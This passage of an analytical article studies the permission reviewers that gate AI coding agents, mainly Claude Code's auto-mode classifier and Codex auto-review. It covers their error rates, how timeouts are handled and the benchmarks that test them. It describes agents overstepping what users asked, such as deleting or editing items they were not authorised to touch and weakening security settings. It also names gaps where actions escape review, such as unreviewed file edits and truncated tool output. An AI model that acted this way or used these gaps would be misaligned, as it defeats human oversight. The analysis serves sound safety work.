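If wrong blocks do little harm, that is a reason to block more readily. In the example from the first section, with 100 dangerous actions among 100,000, stopping after the first stage would prevent about 10 more dangerous actions and wrongly block about 8,100 more harmless ones. That would reduce total harm if a miss were more than about 780 times as harmful as a wrong block. Deleting a company's database is easily 780 times as harmful as a wrong block that leads to a retry of a few seconds.

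If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. At the first stage's false positive rate of 8.5%, a session would reach twenty wrong blocks after about 235 harmless reviewed actions, compared with about 5,000 at the 0.4% rate of both stages together. A time limit that removed the second stage would therefore bring back many of the prompts that auto mode was meant to replace.

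Claude Code has nobody to ask during an unattended run. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, Claude Code ended such a run once the run reached the threshold. Now the action doesn't run and the agent keeps working, which wastes less completed work but may leave part of the task unfinished.

It is hard to tell from companies' experience with auto mode how many blocks are wrong. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article Anthropic published about its customers, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but wrong blocks alone could produce a similar rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless reviewed actions would have a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. If only the classifier's first stage reviewed those actions, the chance would be about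 90%.

### People who approve by habit

If blocks send decisions back to the user, it matters how well users make them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compared the classifier with 1,053 professional testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

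The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that auto mode had allowed, so adding their judgment to the classifier's would have caught very little more. Both let the remaining 110 dangerous commands through.

Testers also got worse as they saw more prompts, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Some of the testers' decline may have occurred because people who approved quickly reached 50 prompts sooner. But the decline resembles the students' drift towards approval in the face-matching experiments.

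The testers' errors appear to come from habit rather than a deadline, since Anthropic describes no time limit on the prompts. Dangerous commands were also rare among many routine ones, and observers tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. The study therefore can't show how well people would review commands under a time limit, though a limit would do little harm to the accuracy of reviewers who barely read the prompts.

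Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for either side of this comparison, but it does report that users in general approve 97% of permission prompts. If the testers had wrongly refused 3% of harmless commands, their d′ would have been only about 0.8, with a very strong lean towards approval. Without the actual false-positive rates for early and late prompts, nobody can tell whether the testers got worse at recognising danger or just became more willing to approve.

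Another reason for caution is that Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, not on code they owned, so they may have cared less about damage. The classifier would have to be far worse than Anthropic reports to catch fewer dangerous commands than a reviewer who stops one in seven, but developers who read each command carefully may stop many more. Users seem able to pay attention to some requests, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts.

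Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Someone about to change a live database might well prefer to approve each step, and one engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he does this when working on production systems.

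### Requests with unclear limits

An independent test found much higher error rates. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, which contains 128 requests with a clear aim but unclear limits. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also holds other people's jobs with similar names. Other requests concern old code branches, stored files and faulty services. For each request, the researchers decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to touch.

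The researchers ran the requests in April 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. Another Claude model labeled each of the 253 actions that changed something as dangerous or safe, and it agreed with a human on 44 of the 50 actions the researchers checked. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 dangerous actions, a miss rate of 81.0%, and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 19.8%.

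Part of the gap comes from actions that the classifier never saw. The agent made 93 of the changes by editing files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review, and 51 of these were dangerous. The test's lists of jobs and stored files were in the project folder, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an item, it often edited the list instead. In most software projects, editing a file is easier to reverse than deleting a stored object, so the test probably makes the exemption look worse than it usually is. The exemption would be just as dangerous in a project whose files control live systems.

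These unreviewed edits account for about 44% of the misses, but the classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it reviewed. It missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. It therefore blocked safe actions slightly more often than dangerous ones, which gives a d′ of about zero.

That figure makes auto mode look worse than it is, because it pools very different tasks. Most of the wrong blocks came from restarting services, where nearly all the actions were safe, and most of the misses came from deleting stored files, where nearly all were dangerous. On the job-cancelling task, which had many of both, auto mode blocked 15 of 32 dangerous actions and 6 of 57 safe ones, for a d′ of about 1.2, still far below the 3.6 from Anthropic's own data.

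The remaining gap seems to come mainly from the kind of case tested. In Anthropic's data, the harmless actions were everyday work and the dangerous ones were incidents somebody had noticed. In AmPermBench, the permitted and forbidden items are side by side and may differ by one letter in a name. The classifier often can't determine who owns an item, because Anthropic withholds the agent's tool output from it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement, had warned that risky actions might pass when the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% and Anthropic's 17% describe different workloads and don't contradict each other.

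Some of the wrong blocks may also reflect a disagreement about what counts as permission. The researchers counted an action as authorised if its target matched the user's description, even when the user said something as vague as that a job "could use attention". Under Anthropic's rules, the classifier should treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. A block that follows those rules can therefore count as a false positive in the benchmark. The agent also sometimes retried a blocked restart, and the researchers counted each attempt separately.

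The classifier blocked more often when the request concerned a live system, but it got no better at telling permitted targets from forbidden ones. Misses fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while false positives rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

### More evidence instead of more time

A longer review can't help if the decisive fact is missing from what the reviewer reads. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. A file in the project determines what it deletes, so the same command can be harmless in one project and destroy the source code in another.

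Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites an important file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the classifier blocked the command in 3.9% of the safe versions. The classifier was an OpenAI model and the agent was another company's model, so these results reflect auto mode's design more than Anthropic's own models.

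They then replaced auto mode's classifier with a reviewer based on the same OpenAI model. The reviewer ran each command in an isolated copy of the project, read a short report of the changes, and undid the command if it decided to block it. Harm fell to 6.9% and blocked twins to 2.0%, as expected when a monitor gains sensitivity.

Anthropic has made smaller changes of the same kind. Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before a command that would discard it, and shows the classifier the result. After the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the project, such as whether its code was public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not report how the false positive rate changed, so the improvement could come partly from the classifier blocking more actions overall.

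Better evidence can also shorten the slowest reviews. In Wu and colleagues' tests on a separate set of coding tasks, their reviewer took a median of 3.3 seconds with text alone and 3.2 seconds with the report of effects added. The slowest 5% of reviews took at least 11.4 seconds without the report and 6.4 seconds with it. Running the command in the isolated copy added about half a second if the reviewer allowed the command and 1.5 seconds if it did not. A ten-second limit would therefore have cut off more than one in twenty of the text-only reviews, but fewer of those with the report.

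## OpenAI's Codex: what happens when the reviewer runs out of time

Most actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, don't need review because they run in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. By default, Codex can read files, edit the project folder and run commands there, but it can't use the network. Anything beyond those limits needs approval. Until April 2026, Codex had to ask the user, unless the user had switched to Full Access, a mode without a sandbox or approvals.

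That month OpenAI released a third option, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. When Codex asks to leave the sandbox, a separate model approves or denies the request before the action runs. At launch this reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to low reasoning effort. In OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at spotting risk and working out what the user wanted, so the need for quick, cheap reviews may already have made the reviewer somewhat less accurate.

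According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads the exact request and a shortened record of the conversation. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, it also sees the output of the agent's tools, and it can run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and denies 7. After four of the denials, Codex finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

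### What a 99.1% approval rate shows

OpenAI also ran the reviewer on a sample of real requests from March 2026 that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% can't be treated as a false-positive rate, because users can approve harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did with most of the dangerous commands they saw.

Like the platforms' removal rates in Germany, a single denial rate is consistent with many combinations of errors. If the reviewer catches 90% of dangerous requests in real use, a denial rate of 0.9% implies a false-positive rate of about 0.8% when one request in 1,000 is dangerous, 0.45% when one in 200 is, and zero when one in 100 is. The false-positive rate can't be much above 0.9% while dangerous requests are rare. But the approval rate doesn't measure misses, because a reviewer that approved everything would have a 100% approval rate.

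A useful reviewer can also have a high approval rate. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. This contradicts the advice in *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* (Vaughan, 2026), an article on an independent blog about Codex, that a reviewer approving more than 99% of requests adds delay without value.

OpenAI measured misses on partly synthetic test cases because its own traffic contains too few dangerous ones. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, where the agent goes further than the user wanted, for example by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. It denied 99.3% of actions resulting from prompt injection, where planted instructions direct the agent to run an attacker's code, leak secrets or upload files. That figure drops to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz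 and colleagues add that most of the missed cases were not very serious, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer's decisions on them.

If the false-positive rate is 0.9%, d′ for overeager actions is about 3.7, close to the 3.6 for Claude Code's two stages. The companies used different test cases, so the similar values don't show that the two reviewers are equally good.

### Ninety seconds, then a block

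The first version of the reviewer's public code, *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, dates from March 2026, when OpenAI called the reviewer "Guardian". It gives the reviewer 90 seconds to reach a verdict. If the reviewer takes longer, Codex cancels the review and blocks the action. Codex also blocks the action if the review crashes or returns an unreadable answer. OpenAI's documentation doesn't state the time limit, so it may differ in later versions. The system still failed closed in April, according to Vaughan's *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts*.

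A ninety-second limit is generous. Wu and colleagues' text-only reviewer of coding agents' commands finished 95% of its reviews in less than about 11 seconds. If Codex's reviews are similar, the limit rarely cuts off a review of a hard case, and most timeouts come from an overloaded server or a bad connection. The limit would then hardly change the reviewer's sensitivity, and nearly all its effect on errors would come from the timeout default.

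The code also limits how much the reviewer reads. For instance, it truncates each tool result to about 1,000 tokens, so the reviewer can lack a relevant detail no matter how much time it has.

In the March version, the reviewer gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and Codex approved scores below 80. Codex recorded a timeout as a high-risk denial with a score of 100. The agent received the same message as after a real denial, which said that the risk was unacceptable and that the agent must not use a workaround to get the same result. Vaughan reports that operators looked for faults in their security policies when the problem was a slow network or server.

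OpenAI changed this in April. Codex still blocks the action, but it reports the timeout separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone is "not proof that the action is unsafe".

The arithmetic supports the change. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the reviewer denies 90.3% of dangerous requests and 0.9% of harmless ones. A denial then raises the chance that a request is dangerous from 0.1% to about 9%. A timeout leaves the chance at 0.1% if dangerous and harmless requests are equally likely to time out. Even if dangerous requests were three times as likely to time out, the chance would rise only to 0.3%.

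The agent should therefore respond differently to a denial and a timeout. After a denial, it shouldn't simply submit the same action again. If the reviewer's errors were independent, a dangerous action submitted twice would be approved at least once 18% of the time, compared with 9.7% for a single submission. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the increase would be smaller. After a timeout, the reviewer hasn't reached a verdict, so the agent can submit the same action again to get one. Telling the agent to find a safer method would waste work if the original method was fine, and the replacement might be worse.

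Codex also stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, so that the agent doesn't keep making requests that are refused. If timeouts counted as denials, a server that stalled for four and a half minutes could end a long task.

### Comparing the defaults

Blocking is only one option when time runs out. The table compares five defaults for 100,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. It uses the same two error rates and assumes, only for illustration, that a random 5% of reviews time out.

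| What happens at the limit | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests allowed | Further waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews time out | 899 | 9.7 | None |
| Block | 5,849 | 9.2 | None |
| Allow and log | 854 | 14.2 | None |
| Retry once, then block | 1,147 | 9.7 | Up to 90 seconds |
| Ask a person | 1,004 | 13.5 | Until the person answers |
| Choose by severity | 1,354 | 10.2 | None |

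**Block.** Compared with a reviewer that always finishes, blocking prevents half a miss and adds almost 5,000 wrong blocks per 100,000 requests. Many of these blocks need not be permanent, since the agent can resubmit a request once it knows that the request was never judged. In practice, Codex's default can therefore work like a retry if the agent chooses to resubmit.

**Allowing the request and logging it** keeps the agent moving but lets through every dangerous request whose review was late. The log helps with damage that someone can undo. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an AI system that reads Codex's logs after a security alert, including the original request and the approval decisions, to help OpenAI's security team tell an attack from a harmless mistake.

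A developer's gate may also be weaker than they realise. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 open-source agent programs and found that most of their calls to language models had some checks around them, but 63% of the safeguards those calls needed were missing or inadequate.

**Retrying** looks best in the table because the example assumes that a second attempt is as likely to finish as the first. That is reasonable if the connection dropped, but if the server was overloaded, the second attempt will probably time out too, after another 90 seconds, and it adds to the load. A system that retries needs a limit on attempts and a default for when they run out.

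The figures in the **Ask a person** row assume that people stop 13.6% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and refuse 3% of harmless ones. At those rates, asking a person prevents few of the misses that allowing every request would cause. More attentive people would do better, but Vaughan warns that people used to automatic approval may assume the automated reviewer would have caught anything dangerous, and so approve the few requests that reach them.

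A person may also take a long time or be away, since Auto-review exists largely so that agents can run unattended. This default then needs its own time limit. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, allows ten minutes for some approvals. The agent's time budget also has to allow for the wait. ConnectOnion's *An Approval Is Not Execution Time* (2026) describes a test in which a person carefully read and approved a Codex command, but the agent's turn timed out because the reading had used up its budget. The developers now pause the turn's timer while a person decides.

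In the Alignment Flywheel, an architecture proposed by Malomgré and Simoens, the default when the reviewer is late depends on the action's risk. The system blocks high-risk actions, such as irreversible operations and those that use special privileges, and sends them for a priority audit. Lower-risk actions may run, but the system must log them and escalate them for later review. After repeated timeouts, the whole system switches to a restricted mode so that one slow component doesn't bring down everything that depends on it.

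The table is based on a hypothetical quick rule that labels 80% of dangerous requests and 10% of harmless ones as high-risk. The high-risk group then has one dangerous request for every 125 harmless ones, and the remaining group has one for about every 4,500. Blocking a late request is worthwhile in the high-risk group if a miss is more than 125 times as harmful as a wrong block, and in the other group if it is more than about 4,500 times as harmful. If the harm ratio is between those two values, a single default will be too strict for one group or too lax for the other. Outside that range, the same default suits both groups.

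This depends on a way to judge severity that still works when the reviewer fails. Codex already has part of one, since OpenAI requires approval for any connected app's tool labeled "destructive". Shell commands have no such labels, and a short one can do a lot of damage. Malomgré and Simoens list latency as needing further study, so nobody yet knows how well their rule works under real delays.

### Users who switch the reviewer off

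Blocking by default has a less direct disadvantage. If a slow service keeps stopping harmless work, users may decide that the reviewer is unreliable and turn it off.

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI has seen users frustrated by manual approval switch to Full Access or write rules that are far too broad. A sizable minority inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", and such commands can do almost anything. OpenAI makes a similar point about its automatic code reviewer, arguing that defences often fail because they are impractical rather than technically wrong.

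In the example, failing closed allows 9.2 dangerous requests and failing open allows 14.2. But if blocking leads some users to switch off review, all of their dangerous requests get through, and failing closed allows more overall once those users account for more than about 5.5% of dangerous requests. This break-even point is always slightly above the timeout rate. If 1% of reviews timed out, it would be 1.1%. This rough calculation assumes that no users switch off review when it fails open, and that Full Access stops no dangerous requests, although OpenAI also trains the agent to follow its policies.

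Nobody has published evidence that timeouts, as opposed to constant prompts, drive users away. A user whose agent loses 90 seconds twice a day probably won't change the settings. Vaughan argues that failing closed is the right choice for a security gate, and suggests that anyone who wants to change it should ask whether the reviewer suits their work. Clear timeout labels also answer part of the objection, because a user who can see that the server was slow has no reason to think the reviewer is too strict. The label doesn't shorten the delay, though, and an agent that waits for a verdict on every download will still be annoying.

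Wrong blocks can also rise sharply without any change in the time limit. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released new instructions for the reviewer, meant to help it detect dangerous operations better. According to Vaughan (2026), the reviewer then began to flag ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft, and OpenAI withdrew the change. An operator who saw blocks jump that week would have needed to count denials and timeouts separately to know whether to fix the instructions or the server.

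### Fewer and shorter reviews

Asking for fewer reviews is the surest way to reduce timeouts. In OpenAI's illustration, the sandbox cuts the number of reviews by 93%, from 10,000 to 720. If 1% of reviews timed out, timeouts would fall from 100 to about 7. At five seconds per review, total review time would fall from almost 14 hours to one hour.

OpenAI therefore advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox before making the reviewer more lenient. They can give Codex write access to another folder, or add a rule that allows one command, such as the one that runs a project's tests. OpenAI's staff let Codex write to their usual development folders, reach approved websites and view proposed code changes on GitHub without a review.

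Every such exception also creates actions that nobody checks. A sandbox limits the damage an action can do but doesn't check whether the user wanted it, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could misbehave inside the sandbox without the reviewer seeing it. A narrow rule adds little risk, but a rule that allows all Python commands outside the sandbox removes most of the protection, even though it would greatly improve the timeout figures.

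OpenAI has also reduced the work in each review. Since April, a follow-up review sends only what is new in the conversation, unless Codex has condensed or rolled back the record. Vaughan estimates that this is usually fewer than ten items, compared with perhaps 200 in the full record. *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.5 & alpha.6* (Vaughan, 2026) covers pre-release versions from September that mention "prewarming" the reviewer, which presumably means preparing it before a request arrives. Codex skips this step when a person handles approvals. Unlike a shorter time limit, these changes save time without withholding evidence from the reviewer.

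By September the reviewer also had a new name, codex-auto-review, so the error rates from April may not describe the current reviewer. OpenAI says it monitors the delay that reviews add, but it has not published a timeout rate with its results. The 713 approvals and 7 denials in its illustration account for all 720 reviews, so any timeouts must have been counted as denials, and at most 1% of those reviews timed out.
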